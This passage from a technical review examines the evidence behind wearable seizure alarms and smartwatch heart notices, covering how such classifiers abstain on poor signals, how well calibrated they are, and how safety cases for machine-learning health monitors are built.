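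Alerts reached carers for 15 of the 16 seizures, and the other alert failed because the Wi-Fi had disconnected. Seven came during night shifts, when no EEG technicians were on duty. Nurses on the specialist ward responded to three of those seven, with a median response time of 23 seconds. Some staff may not have been carrying the phone that received the alerts, and the researchers suspected that false alarms had reduced confidence in the system. A tired parent with a phone on silent may also miss alerts.

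Carers can also trust the device too much. In 2023, Empatica recalled 1,360 Embrace2 wristbands because the battery might not last the full 48 hours. In its notice, the company reminded customers that the wristband is not a stand-alone monitor and that they need another way of getting help, including while it charges (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Embrace*, 2023).

### Old evidence for new wristbands

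Empatica has changed its hardware several times but still relies on the same basic evidence. In the hospital trial, 124 of the 152 patients wore the E4 and only 28 wore the Embrace, the product the trial was meant to support. The company had compared the two devices' EDA and movement signals and judged them equivalent. The home data came from the Embrace2. EpiMonitor uses another wristband, the EmbracePlus, but runs the same version of the algorithm.

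FDA cleared EpiMonitor without a new prospective trial. Empatica compared the EDA and movement sensors of the old and new wristbands, then tested the algorithm on simulated seizures based on recordings of real ones. It also analysed existing hospital and home recordings to support the low-sensitivity mode. The FDA filing lists the bench tests as "Passed", without figures for how closely the sensors agreed.

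Bench tests can show that the algorithm gives the same answer for the same signal, but it is harder for them to show that a new wristband will record the same signal from a sweating, convulsing arm. Peeters and colleagues found that the EmbracePlus registered few skin conductance responses during mild stress, and cited evidence that it gives lower readings than the E4. This may matter less for convulsions, which involve violent movement and usually a large rise in EDA, but the difference makes testing on real seizures more important.

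In 2025 Empatica moved the EDA electrodes from the inner side of the wrist to the outer side. FDA (2025) also cleared this version on bench tests, without a new clinical study. The skin on the two sides can differ in sweating, hair and contact with the strap, so testing the electronics alone can't show whether readings from the two sides are equivalent.

Later that year, Empatica presented results from home use of EpiMonitor. In *Real-World Performance of an FDA-Cleared Seizure Detector*, Chen, Bistoni and colleagues (2025) followed 35 patients for a total of 2,491 days. The device detected 103 of 107 convulsions, with a corrected sensitivity of 0.94, and gave 0.24 false alarms a day. That is about 598 false alarms, so roughly 15% of all alarms were right. Only 8.3% of the false alarms came at night, or about one every 50 nights.

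These results suggest that the algorithm still works on the new hardware. The seizure labels were better than in the earlier home data because two raters independently reviewed the signals from each alarm or reported seizure, along with patient and carer reports. But the raters had no video or EEG, and they didn't search the rest of the recordings for seizures that nobody noticed. All 35 patients had at least one convulsion during the study, so the share of correct alarms would be lower in a group that included people who had no convulsions.

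Empatica funded the study, and all four authors list the company as their affiliation. Empatica also made the wristbands used in the 2021 hospital trial, and several of that trial's authors owned Empatica shares. Independent neurologists labelled the hospital seizures, which limits the company's influence over the most important judgement. The Montreal study had public funding and also found high sensitivity, which is reassuring, but its 16 seizures are too few to rule out a sensitivity of about 83%.

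### EpiWatch and other types of seizure

EpiWatch is an app that detects tonic–clonic seizures with an Apple Watch, which doesn't measure EDA. The FDA cleared it in March 2025 for use during rest. According to the company's filing, reproduced in Innolitics' *EpiWatch Monitoring System* (2025), the app detected 46 of 47 seizures in 242 hospital patients and raised 56 false alarms in about 675 days. It missed a seizure in a teenager whose arm a carer was holding down. The study left out patients with Lennox–Gastaut or Rett syndrome, which can cause many kinds of seizure or repetitive hand movements.

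| Device and setting | Convulsions detected | False alarms per 24 hours | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empatica, hospital trial, high sensitivity | 65 of 66 | 0.83 | 15% |
| Empatica, hospital trial, Active mode | 63 of 66 | 0.27 | 36% |
| Embrace2, Montreal hospital, Active mode | 16 of 16 | 0.08 | 36% |
| Embrace2, home, low sensitivity, outside rest | 3,907 of 4,782 | 0.29 | 13% |
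| EpiMonitor, home | 103 of 107 | 0.24 | 15% |
| EpiWatch, hospital | 46 of 47 | 0.08 | 45% |

EpiWatch's developers claim a tenfold reduction in false alarms compared with the Embrace, which is true of the two companies' trials. But the Embrace2 matched EpiWatch's rate in Montreal, where it was in Active mode and most patients were adults, so differences in settings and patients could explain much of the gap. EpiWatch's result suggests that a seizure alarm can work well without EDA, at least in hospital. Measuring how much EDA adds to Empatica's device would require comparing versions with and without it on the same recordings.

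Twenty of EpiWatch's 56 false alarms were for other seizures that involved movement. A carer would probably want to know about many of those, and counting all 20 as correct would raise the share of correct alarms to 65%. Every false alarm during sleep accompanied some kind of seizure activity, according to HealthDay's *EpiWatch app has high sensitivity for detecting tonic clonic seizures*. The company funded this study too.

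Alarms may be right less often at home. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes an Apple Watch algorithm that detected every convulsion both in hospital and in daily life. Outside hospital, false alarms rose from 0.05 to 0.13 a day, and the share of alarms that were right fell from 68% to 22%. Only three people in the daily-life group had seizures, so these figures are rough, but a fall is to be expected when people move more and have fewer seizures.

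Results are weaker for focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain and may involve little movement. Mohamed and colleagues pooled nine studies and found a sensitivity of 73.5%, with 2.85 false alarms a day. For tonic–clonic seizures, they found a sensitivity of 89.9% across 31 studies, with 1.43 false alarms a day. The studies differ so much that these averages are only a rough guide. In the three studies restricted to focal seizures, false alarms ranged from 13 to 51 a day.

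In Montreal, the Embrace2 detected none of 510 focal seizures. It isn't designed to detect them, but a family could easily assume that a "seizure alarm" covers every kind. Clinical guidelines recommend wearable alarms only for tonic–clonic seizures, including focal seizures that develop into them.

Heart signals may help detect seizures in some patients with focal epilepsy. In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, a device detected 90.5% of 42 seizures, more than half of them focal. But the researchers tested it only in patients whose heart activity changed enough during a seizure, and 17 of the 36 who had seizures qualified. A doctor would need to identify such patients before prescribing the device.

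### Irregular pulse and high blood pressure

Smartwatches also notify people about possible high blood pressure and possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. These notices are less urgent than seizure alarms, so the watch can collect data for hours or weeks before notifying the wearer, and a doctor can confirm the finding with a proper test. A false notice may still cause worry and unnecessary appointments.

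In the Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, about 0.5% of 419,000 participants received an irregular-pulse notice. Among those who later wore an ECG patch and returned usable recordings, 34% had atrial fibrillation. That figure understates how often the notices were right, because atrial fibrillation can come and go. When the watch sent a notice while someone was wearing the patch, the ECG confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time.

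Apple's blood pressure notice, introduced in 2025, is based on patterns in 30 days of PPG data, not on direct pressure measurements. In the company's validation study, it detected about 41% of people with high blood pressure and wrongly notified about 8% of the others. If 20% of wearers had undiagnosed high blood pressure, about 57% of notices would be correct. That share is far higher than for most seizure alarms because high blood pressure is so common. But most people with high blood pressure would get no notice, so the absence of one isn't a sign of good health.

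### Do seizure alarms prevent injuries or deaths?

Nobody has shown that a seizure alarm reduces injuries or deaths. Most trials measure whether the device detects a seizure, and few follow what happens to the patient. Research on other wearables has the same gap. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care* (Zheng, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies of children and found that most examined feasibility and signal quality instead of outcomes such as mortality.

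Alarms may still save lives, but only if somebody arrives soon enough and knows what to do. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* mentions a probable case of SUDEP in which the wristband sent an alert but nobody came. That alarm would count as a success in a study of sensitivity.

A trial of deaths would have to be very large. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to have an alarm or not, and the death rates in the two groups are λ₁ and λ₂ per person-year. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

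n = 7.84 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

person-years. Mohamed and colleagues cite SUDEP rates as high as 9 per 1,000 person-years among candidates for epilepsy surgery. If alarms halved that rate, the trial would need about 10,500 person-years in total. At a rate of 1 per 1,000, it would need about 94,000. The home data in the 2024 filing amount to only 257 person-years of recording outside rest.

Researchers could more easily study injuries, which are more common, or the time until somebody reaches the patient. They could give half the participants alarms immediately and the rest after a year, so that everyone would eventually get one. Both groups would need to wear the same sensor from the start, with the second group's alerts switched off for the first year, so that researchers could count unnoticed seizures fairly. That raises an ethical problem, because researchers would be withholding alerts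 about convulsions the wristband had detected.

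## Can the system tell when it should not answer?

A classifier gives an answer for every window of signal it receives, even if the wristband is lying on a table. To decide whether to abstain, or withhold that answer, a system can check whether the signal is usable, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the classifier is confident enough. The confidence check helps only if the classifier's confidence scores are accurate. A window can pass one check and fail another. For example, a clean recording from a firefighter on a staircase may not resemble training data recorded from seated students.

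### Is the signal usable?

A signal-quality index is a number that summarises how far a stretch of signal can be trusted. *Comparison of Wearable and Clinical Devices* uses a simple one for EDA, the share of readings below 0.05 µS or above 60 µS. The signal counts as bad if more than 5% of readings fall outside that range, which means seven readings in a 30-second window of 120. A second index counts jumps in conductance faster than 10 µS per second. Both are easy to run on a wristband, but a steady 0.1 µS signal from a loose strap passes both.

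For PPG, the index can make use of the pulse's regular rhythm. A clean pulse signal has most of its power at a few frequencies, while noise spreads its power over many. Spectral entropy measures this spread:

SE = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ N

Here pᵢ is the share of the signal's power at frequency i, and N is the number of frequencies. SE is 0 when all the power is at one frequency and 1 when it is spread evenly.

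*Identification of Ictal Tachycardia in Focal Motor- and Non-Motor Seizures* (Glasstetter, Böttcher and colleagues, 2021) applied this index to E4 recordings of 62 focal seizures and kept only the sections with SE below 0.72. ECG had already shown that heart rate rose in all 62, but the usable PPG showed the rise in only 37 (60%). Movement explains many of the misses. Among seizures that caused no movement themselves, patients were moving for 78% of the period of raised heart rate when PPG missed the rise, compared with 21% when PPG showed it. In seizures that moved the arms or legs, PPG showed the rise in 21 of 35, and in 14 of those 21 the rise came before the movements began. A gate of this kind therefore works best when the warning sign comes before movement starts. Rhythmic jerking might also pass the test because, like a pulse, it concentrates power at a few frequencies.

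### Does the input resemble the training data?

An out-of-distribution score measures how far a window is from the classifier's training data. A simple version measures each feature's distance from its training average in standard deviations, squares these distances and adds them up. The system withholds its answer if the total exceeds a cut-off, such as the value that only 1% of training windows exceed. Another version trains a neural network to compress and rebuild ordinary windows, and treats a window as unfamiliar if the network rebuilds it badly.

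These scores have not worked well on wearable data so far. Alshamrani (2026) combined a signal-quality gate with several such detectors in a system called SafeWear and tested it on 37 people, leaving each person out of training in turn. In these preliminary results, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.539, barely better than chance.

Every new wearer differs from the training data in some way, and most of the differences are harmless, so detecting a difference is not enough reason to withhold an answer. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19 using tabular data, found that two standard tests detected a data shift in every task. The tests could not distinguish the tasks where the model's uncertainty estimates failed badly from those where they remained reliable. A classifier can also be wrong about an input that resembles its training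 data, for example by labelling a hard bicycle ride as stress.

### Is the stated confidence accurate?

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often events occur. Of the windows it scores at about 0.7 for stress, about 70% should be stressful. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts windows into groups by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

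Here n_b is the number of windows in group b, and n is the total.

A classifier can rank readings well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. The artefact detector built by Chai and colleagues usually ranked damaged readings above clean ones, with a median AUROC of 0.94. But in a typical recording its average artefact probability was 21%, while experts had marked only about 7% of the readings as artefacts.

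Developers can correct such scores with labelled data held back from training, but the correction depends on how common events are. Suppose a score of 0.71 is accurate in a laboratory where 30% of windows show stress. If only 2% show stress at work and nothing else changes, the same score should mean about a 10% probability of stress.

A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. A classifier that is ten points overconfident for half its wearers and ten points underconfident for the rest could have an ECE of zero. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking reliability in smaller groups as well as over the whole test set, because a diagnosis may rest on only a few measurements.

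Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, tested whether confidence stays useful when the signal gets worse. The classifier looked for atrial fibrillation in 15,377 stretches of PPG, and recalibration cut its ECE from 0.087 to 0.059. Bench then added random noise to the signals, which made the calibration worse, and tried withholding the less confident half of the answers. The published counts give these error rates:

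| | Original signals | Noisy signals |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 25% | 43% |
| More confident half only | 9% | 43% |

Letting the classifier abstain when unsure removed most errors on the original signals, but on the noisy signals it removed no more than abstaining at random would have, because the classifier was wrong as often when confident as when unsure. The noise was artificial and fairly strong, so real interference may do less damage.

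Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, found a similar problem with real changes of dataset. They trained networks to estimate blood pressure from PPG and tested them on four outside datasets. One network's average error for systolic pressure rose from 12.83 mmHg on familiar data to 19.33 mmHg on one of the outside datasets, while its estimated uncertainty rose only from 10.92 to 12.58 mmHg. If errors follow a bell curve, the average error should be about 0.8 times the estimated uncertainty. By that measure, the network's errors were about 1.5 times as large as its uncertainty estimates implied on familiar data and 1.9 times as large on the outside data.

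Disagreement among five separately trained networks was a clearer warning sign, rising from 3.96 to 10.69 mmHg on the same outside dataset. Such disagreement may be a better reason to abstain than one network's own confidence, though measuring it takes about five times the computation.

### A small conformal example

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the standard method, which needs labelled calibration data that was not used in training. Suppose a developer has 19 such windows of signal, each from a different person, and wants the set to include the right label 90% of the time.

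For each window, the developer calculates a misfit, which is 1 minus the score the classifier gave to the true label. The developer then sorts the 19 misfits from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

where n is the number of calibration windows, α is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Say the 18th misfit is 0.62. For a new window, every label with a misfit of 0.62 or less goes into the set.

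| Score for stress | Misfit of "stress" | Misfit of "calm" | Resulting set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Stress | Alarm |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Stress, calm | Withhold the answer |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Calm | No alarm |

If the new window comes from the same source as the other 19, its misfit is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces more sets with both labels.

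The 90% guarantee applies to the sets, not to the answers the system gives. A set with both labels is always right, so if 40 windows in 100 produce such a set, all ten permitted errors can fall among the other 60, where the system answers, for an error rate of 17%. The guarantee is also an average over all windows, so a system can meet it while missing every rare event. Calibrating on events alone avoids this, but requires at least nine recorded events for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee.

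The counting argument requires the old and new windows to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new wearer, a hotter day or a different wristband can break this condition, and so can overlap between windows. Nineteen overlapping windows from the same quiet ten minutes are nearly identical, so a window from an hour later is much more likely to fall outside their range than the formula implies.

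*Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal prediction on EEG recordings with six types of event. All four versions fell well short of their targets on new patients. Even with a random split of the recordings, the standard version's sets contained the right label only 53% of the time against a target of 80%, while a version that calibrated on similar recordings reached 87%. The 53% is puzzling, because a random split should make the data exchangeable, so differences between patients can't explain it. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, coverage after the data shifted ranged from 12% to 100% against a target of 90%. It had been between 84% and 99.9% on the earlier validation data, so a developer would have had little warning.

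### Subject 14

In *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026) built a monitor to catch a failure that average accuracy hides. They trained a random forest on wrist data from WESAD and tested it on people left out of training. The forest averaged 93.0% accuracy but detected none of Subject 14's 21 stress windows. Because calm windows far outnumber stress windows, accuracy for this person could still have been as high as 78%.

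The monitor examines how a wearer's signals relate to each other. For each 60-second window, it measures how closely EDA, heart rate and skin temperature move together, both at the same moment and with delays of up to ten seconds. It then calculates how far this pattern lies from the wearer's own average without stress, and ranks the distance against the K windows used for that average:

p = (1 + number of reference windows at least as far away) / (K + 1)

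If p is 0.05 or more, the system passes the window to the classifier. If p is between 0.025 and 0.05, it waits for the next window, and if p is below 0.025, it abstains. The system can abstain only if K is at least 40, which takes 20.5 minutes of recording when windows start every 30 seconds. The formula resembles conformal prediction, but Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a formal guarantee because the windows overlap.

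The monitor withheld an answer for three of Subject 14's 21 stress windows. The classifier labelled the other 18 as calm, so the system still detected no stress in this person. False alerts hardly changed in either WESAD or Stress-Predict, a dataset of 35 people who did Stroop and interview tasks.

| False alerts | WESAD | Stress-Predict |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 29 | 94 |
| Monitor | 27 | 92 |
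| Same number of windows withheld at random | 29 | 87 |
| Same number withheld for low confidence | 25 | 71 |

The monitor's reductions in false alerts were not statistically significant in either dataset, and withholding the least confident answers removed more false alerts in both. The monitor had little chance to do better on WESAD, because the windows without stress seem to be the same ones used to build each wearer's reference. If so, the formula lets it withhold only the two most unusual of these windows per person, or 30 out of about 1,100. In Stress-Predict, the classifier itself was poor and detected only 12.9% of stress windows.

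Farahani and colleagues also report that people with more unusual signal patterns had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.607 in WESAD. This result is due to Subject 14, without whom the correlation was 0.185, which is in the opposite direction and not significant. In an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, one person who is far from the average on both measures can outweigh everyone else. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values and so limits the effect of extreme ones, was 0.016 with everyone included. In Stress-Predict, the ordinary correlation was −0.412, but the rank correlation of −0.300 was not significant.

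The team also chose a different version of the monitor for each dataset after comparing results, and neither version worked on the other dataset. It is still unclear what went wrong with Subject 14. The recording passed basic checks for missing data and plausible heartbeats, but EDA and temperature were coarsely quantised, and the researchers could not rule out movement or poor contact. This person may also have found the task less stressful than it was labelled.

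### When people take silence for safety

A withheld answer can mislead the person who was expecting one. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients described in written cases of acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, the clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment more often than they did without the AI.

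This happened even though the screen showed the doctors that the model was deferring to them, and they had confirmed that this did not mean the patient was well. A parent whose wristband app stays silent gets a weaker hint that the model has deferred. The study tested doctors on written cases, so the size of the effect could be quite different at home, but developers can't assume that people behave as they would without the device.

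A system is also likely to abstain when an answer is most needed. *Artificial intelligence in wearable seizure detection devices* notes that seizures cause movements and muscle activity that distort the signals. A system that rejects every distorted window could therefore fail to raise an alarm during a seizure.

A missing signal can itself be a sign of an emergency. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* describes a person whose heart stopped while they were cycling alone. The pulse vanished from the wristband's PPG, and 8 to 10 seconds later the accelerometer recorded a fall, then stillness. A simple quality gate would have treated the missing pulse as a bad recording, but the fall and stillness made cardiac arrest much more likely than a loose strap. The researchers worked this out afterwards from stored data, so no alarm sounded at the time.

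### What the system should do instead

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists three options for a case the classifier declines to answer: a human expert, a more powerful model, or further data collection. With a wearable alarm, the people relying on it have to know when monitoring has stopped. "No seizure detected" and "not monitoring" should look and sound different, and the "not monitoring" message should reach the carer as well as the wearer, because the wearer may be asleep or unconscious.

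Choosing how long to wait before alerting someone to a lost signal is hard. Convulsions in Empatica's hospital trial lasted 85 seconds on average, so a two-minute gap could hide an entire convulsion. But alerting for every such gap would add to alarm fatigue. A system could wait longer when the accelerometer shows ordinary activity, and alert sooner when the signal disappears after a fall or violent shaking.

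When one signal is too noisy, a system can often use other sensors instead. The Fitbit stress feature developed by Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues switches between three models. In daily life, the pulse signal was too noisy to measure heart rate variability in 38.9% of minutes and heart rate in 9.8%. The watch then switches to a model that needs fewer signals, and the last of these uses only EDA and skin temperature. That model detected 25% of stressful minutes, compared with 41% for the model that also used heart rate. A wearer should therefore be able to see when the watch is using its weakest model.

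Within one sensor, one colour of light can back up another. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* reports three false alerts, two of which occurred when the green signal was weak but the red and infrared signals still showed a pulse.

Some defibrillator algorithms collect better data before deciding, and others sometimes give no decision. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, describe a commercial algorithm that pauses chest compressions to check a cleaner ECG when it detects a rhythm that may need a shock. It does so in 27.7% of analyses. Another commercial algorithm gives no decision in about 30% of analyses, and its published performance figures exclude them. Lim and colleagues' own system gave no decision for 1.07–1.48%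 of segments in their main test, and they kept those segments in the results.

Leaving withheld cases out of the calculation can make a system look better when it has become worse. The table compares sensitivity for the WESAD stress classifier when used with Farahani and colleagues' monitor, and for Bench's atrial fibrillation classifier when run on the original signals with the less confident half of its answers withheld. The figures come from the published counts and rates.

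| Sensitivity | Stress classifier | Atrial fibrillation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 77% | 40% |
| With abstention, answered windows only | 78% | 66% |
| With abstention, all events counted | 74% | 21% |

In WESAD, the monitor withheld answers on about ten stress windows that the classifier had labelled correctly and six that it had missed. Sensitivity on the answered windows rose slightly, but the wearers would have received fewer correct alerts. The figures in the last row apply only if nothing replaces a withheld answer. A repeat measurement could recover some of the atrial fibrillation cases, since the condition often lasts long enough, but a convulsion may be over by then.

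The same assumption affects abstention rules based on penalties for errors. Bench also tried withholding the answers with the highest expected penalty. If p is the estimated probability of atrial fibrillation, the expected penalty is (1 − p) × the penalty for a false alarm for a positive answer, and p × the penalty for a missed case for a negative one. With the highest penalty for missed cases, this rule reduced the average penalty by 13.2% compared with withholding the least confident answers. But when it withheld half the answers, 89% of the withheld answers were warnings, including 1,941 correct ones. The average includes only the remaining answers, so withholding a correct warning adds no penalty. Bench describes the calculation as a toy model and assumes that a cheap repeat measurement follows.

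Developers should also say which hours they counted. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues report 100% availability for the Fitbit feature, but they counted only the minutes with some usable signal. A buyer needs to know how many hours the device was worn, how many of those hours had an answer, and how many real events happened in the rest. If a monitor gives no answer for 5% of the night but half the convulsions happen in those minutes, the 5% figure is very misleading.

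## What would a safety case have to show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out the judgement that a monitor can be relied on, so that others can check it. That judgement can't rest only on the monitor's sensitivity, its false alarms and the hours when it gives no answer, because the performance needed depends on the use. A sensitivity of 90% may be enough for a warning that backs up a watchful colleague, but far too low for one that replaces the colleague.

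The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents. Under this approach the regulator sets goals, and the company, which usually knows its technology better, has to show how it meets them.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the case has to define which pump, what counts as routine and how safe is adequate. That claim is then split into one claim per hazard: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. Each of these is split further until evidence, such as a test result, can support it directly. Hawkins keeps this argument separate from the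 reasons for trusting it, such as the testers' competence, because mixing them produces long documents in which readers lose sight of the main dangers.

### From a hazard to a number

In ordinary software, engineers can trace a safety requirement to the code that meets it. A trained classifier has no such code, so the evidence has to come from its data, training and tests. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for assembling this evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

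The hazard is that the car drives through a stop sign. The developers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles is acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide that by the number of signs on a typical 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames as the car approaches, and the car needs room to brake, so the requirement becomes detecting the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A separate requirement limits false detections to under 1% of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

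The developers choose a machine-learning score only after that. In the example, it is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a measure that accounts for missed signs, false detections and signs located in the wrong place. The detector also has to reach that score in rain, fog and glare.

For a wearable, a window corresponds to a frame, and a seizure or collapse corresponds to a sign. Stress researchers tend to work in the opposite direction: they start with a high accuracy and then suggest a use for it. A figure of 95% of frames can't simply be converted into a share of signs, because a branch may hide a sign in every frame. The same is true of other scores per window. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

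### The six stages of AMLAS

Before choosing an algorithm, developers describe the system, its surroundings and the classifier's job within it. For a wearable, the description covers who wears it, where on the body it sits, what the wearer is doing, who receives the alarm and what that person does next. The main evidence is a hazard analysis. The English health service's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends including clinicians in this analysis, because engineers are unlikely to identify the right hazards on their own. For a workplace alarm, firefighters or train drivers would fill that role.

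In the requirements stage, developers turn the safety needs into targets for performance and robustness. An alarm needs limits on missed events, false alarms and delay, and a stated range of temperatures, movements and strap tensions in which those limits apply. Experts or simulations then have to confirm that a classifier meeting the targets would make the whole system safe. The health service guidance warns that a model with excellent average performance can still be unsafe, because it can fail in rare conditions that had few examples in its data.

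At the data stage, a safety case has to show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Data are relevant if they come from the same device and the same kinds of people as the intended use, and accurate if the reference labels and their timing are right. They are balanced if there are enough examples of each class, including the rare dangerous one, and complete if they cover the combinations that matter, such as a hot, active wearer with weak skin responses. A table of hours and events for each combination, with the gaps left visible, would be useful evidence. In the York example, the road images came from Germany, so developers had to remove signs that don't appear on British roads. Adapting data from seated students for use with firefighters would need a far bigger correction.

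While training models, the team logs each one it tries and why it keeps or rejects it. A reviewer can then see whether the reported score was the best of three attempts or three thousand. The log should also explain how the team balanced missed events against false alarms.

Verification needs separate data, collected and managed by someone outside the development team, with plenty of realistic hard cases. Paterson and colleagues suggest increasing the fog in test images until the detector fails, then comparing that level with the fog expected on the road. A wristband team could run a similar test by loosening the strap in steps. Empatica's hospital trial, with its frozen algorithm and independent neurologists, is a good model for the rest of this stage. Mathematical proofs can sometimes show that small changes in the input won't change the classifier's answer, but the methods don't yet work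 for many of the large networks used in industry.

The team begins deployment by logging its assumptions about the sensor, processor and software. A small device may store the model's numbers less precisely than the computer that trained it, so the team has to repeat its tests on the device. For a wearable alarm, the evidence should also cover the phone, the network and the person who has to notice the alert.

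The York team has applied all six stages of AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, whose two main hazards are missing a real fire and reporting a false one. AMLAS is less suitable for a classifier that keeps retraining on its wearer's data. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises it for concentrating on development and not fully addressing systems that learn or adapt in use.

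### A risk register for a wrist monitor

Alsuleman, Duncan and Thompson (2025), in *Screening of Atrial Fibrillation using Wearable PPG Devices*, carried out the early part of a similar process at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. They imagined a wristband that uses PPG to look for atrial fibrillation in patients waiting for an ECG, to help doctors decide whom to test first. A wrong result would change a patient's place in the queue, not their diagnosis, so the researchers gave several risks lower severity ratings.

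They interviewed specialists from universities, industry and the health service for an hour each, and compiled a register of 57 risks. Each entry has a cause, a severity and a likelihood from 1 to 5, a way to monitor the risk and a proposed mitigation. These are some of the entries:

| Risk | Severity × likelihood | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Another serious illness looks like atrial fibrillation | 4 × 4 = 16 | Train the classifier to recognise more conditions |
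| Fewer missed cases mean more false ones, and the reverse | 4 × 4 = 16 | Separate modes for screening and monitoring |
| The ranking ignores age and other clinical risks | 5 × 3 = 15 | Add clinical data |
| Readings are worse on darker skin | 3 × 4 = 12 | More varied training data, infrared light |
| Patients take the device off | 2 × 5 = 10 | Show the time or heart rate, so that it is visibly working |
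| The software misses atrial fibrillation | 3 × 3 = 9 | A more sensitive mode when patients report symptoms |
| The model treats atrial fibrillation itself as "uncertain" | 4 × 2 = 8 | Check that uncertain results are equally common in ill and healthy people |

The scores help sort a long list of risks, but they are a poor guide to which risks are acceptable. A severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 2 in any measurable sense, and multiplying severity by likelihood ranks patients taking the device off above the software missing their condition. The last score in the table also looks low, because the register rates that risk as unlikely but cites real-world data in the same entry showing that inconclusive smartwatch results were significantly more common among people with the disease.

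Alsuleman and colleagues recommend checking a classifier's uncertainty estimates for both calibration and sharpness, which is how close the stated probabilities come to 0 or 1. A model that gives every patient the average risk is well calibrated but useless for ranking them. For fairness, they suggest comparing accuracy between groups, and cite a study of high blood pressure in which a PPG classifier's accuracy varied with skin tone. They know of no established way to check summaries for a whole patient, such as the probability of any atrial fibrillation during the monitoring period. This is a serious gap because doctors would act on those summaries.

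The team did not have time to do the design and measurement parts of its plan, and it describes the register as a rough draft. There was no device to test, and the register has no scores for the risks that would remain after mitigation. A manufacturer could use it as a thorough list of things to investigate, but would still have to show that the mitigations work, for example that infrared light reduces the difference in performance between skin tones.

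### A stress monitor for firefighters

*Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* (Birkenmaier, Kanuganti and Stork, 2026) presents a stress classifier developed with firefighters in mind. The paper is among the WESAD studies that Liu and Ning criticised for data leakage.

The classifier uses only EDA from WESAD's chest strap. Software cleans the signal and cuts it into 60-second windows that start 30 seconds apart. It then calculates 20 hand-designed features and adds 32 from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained mainly to rebuild the signal produced barely useful features, with 54.2% accuracy on people left out of training. Training it on the stress labels as well raised accuracy to 89.0%. The hand-designed features alone reached 95.11%, and both sets together reached 98.62%, with a sensitivity of 97.58% and a specificity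 of 98.92%.

Birkenmaier and colleagues call their system a foundation and don't claim that it is ready for use at a fire. They say the ultimate test would be with firefighters in training and on real calls. They expect heat and exertion to add noise and to raise skin conductance even without psychological stress. They also acknowledge that the sample is small and that a chest strap is less practical than a wristband.

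The description of the test leaves some doubt about the 98.62%. The team describes scaling the features using the complete dataset in one place and only the training participants in another. It also chose the classifier's settings using the complete dataset. The team argues that training new classifiers for each test prevents leakage, but they all use those same settings. Nor does it say explicitly whether it retrained the autoencoder without each test person. If it didn't, that person's stress labels helped shape 32 of the 52 features. Leakage through the autoencoder couldn't explain the 95.11% from hand-designed features alone, so the system probably works well on WESAD, if not quite as well as reported.

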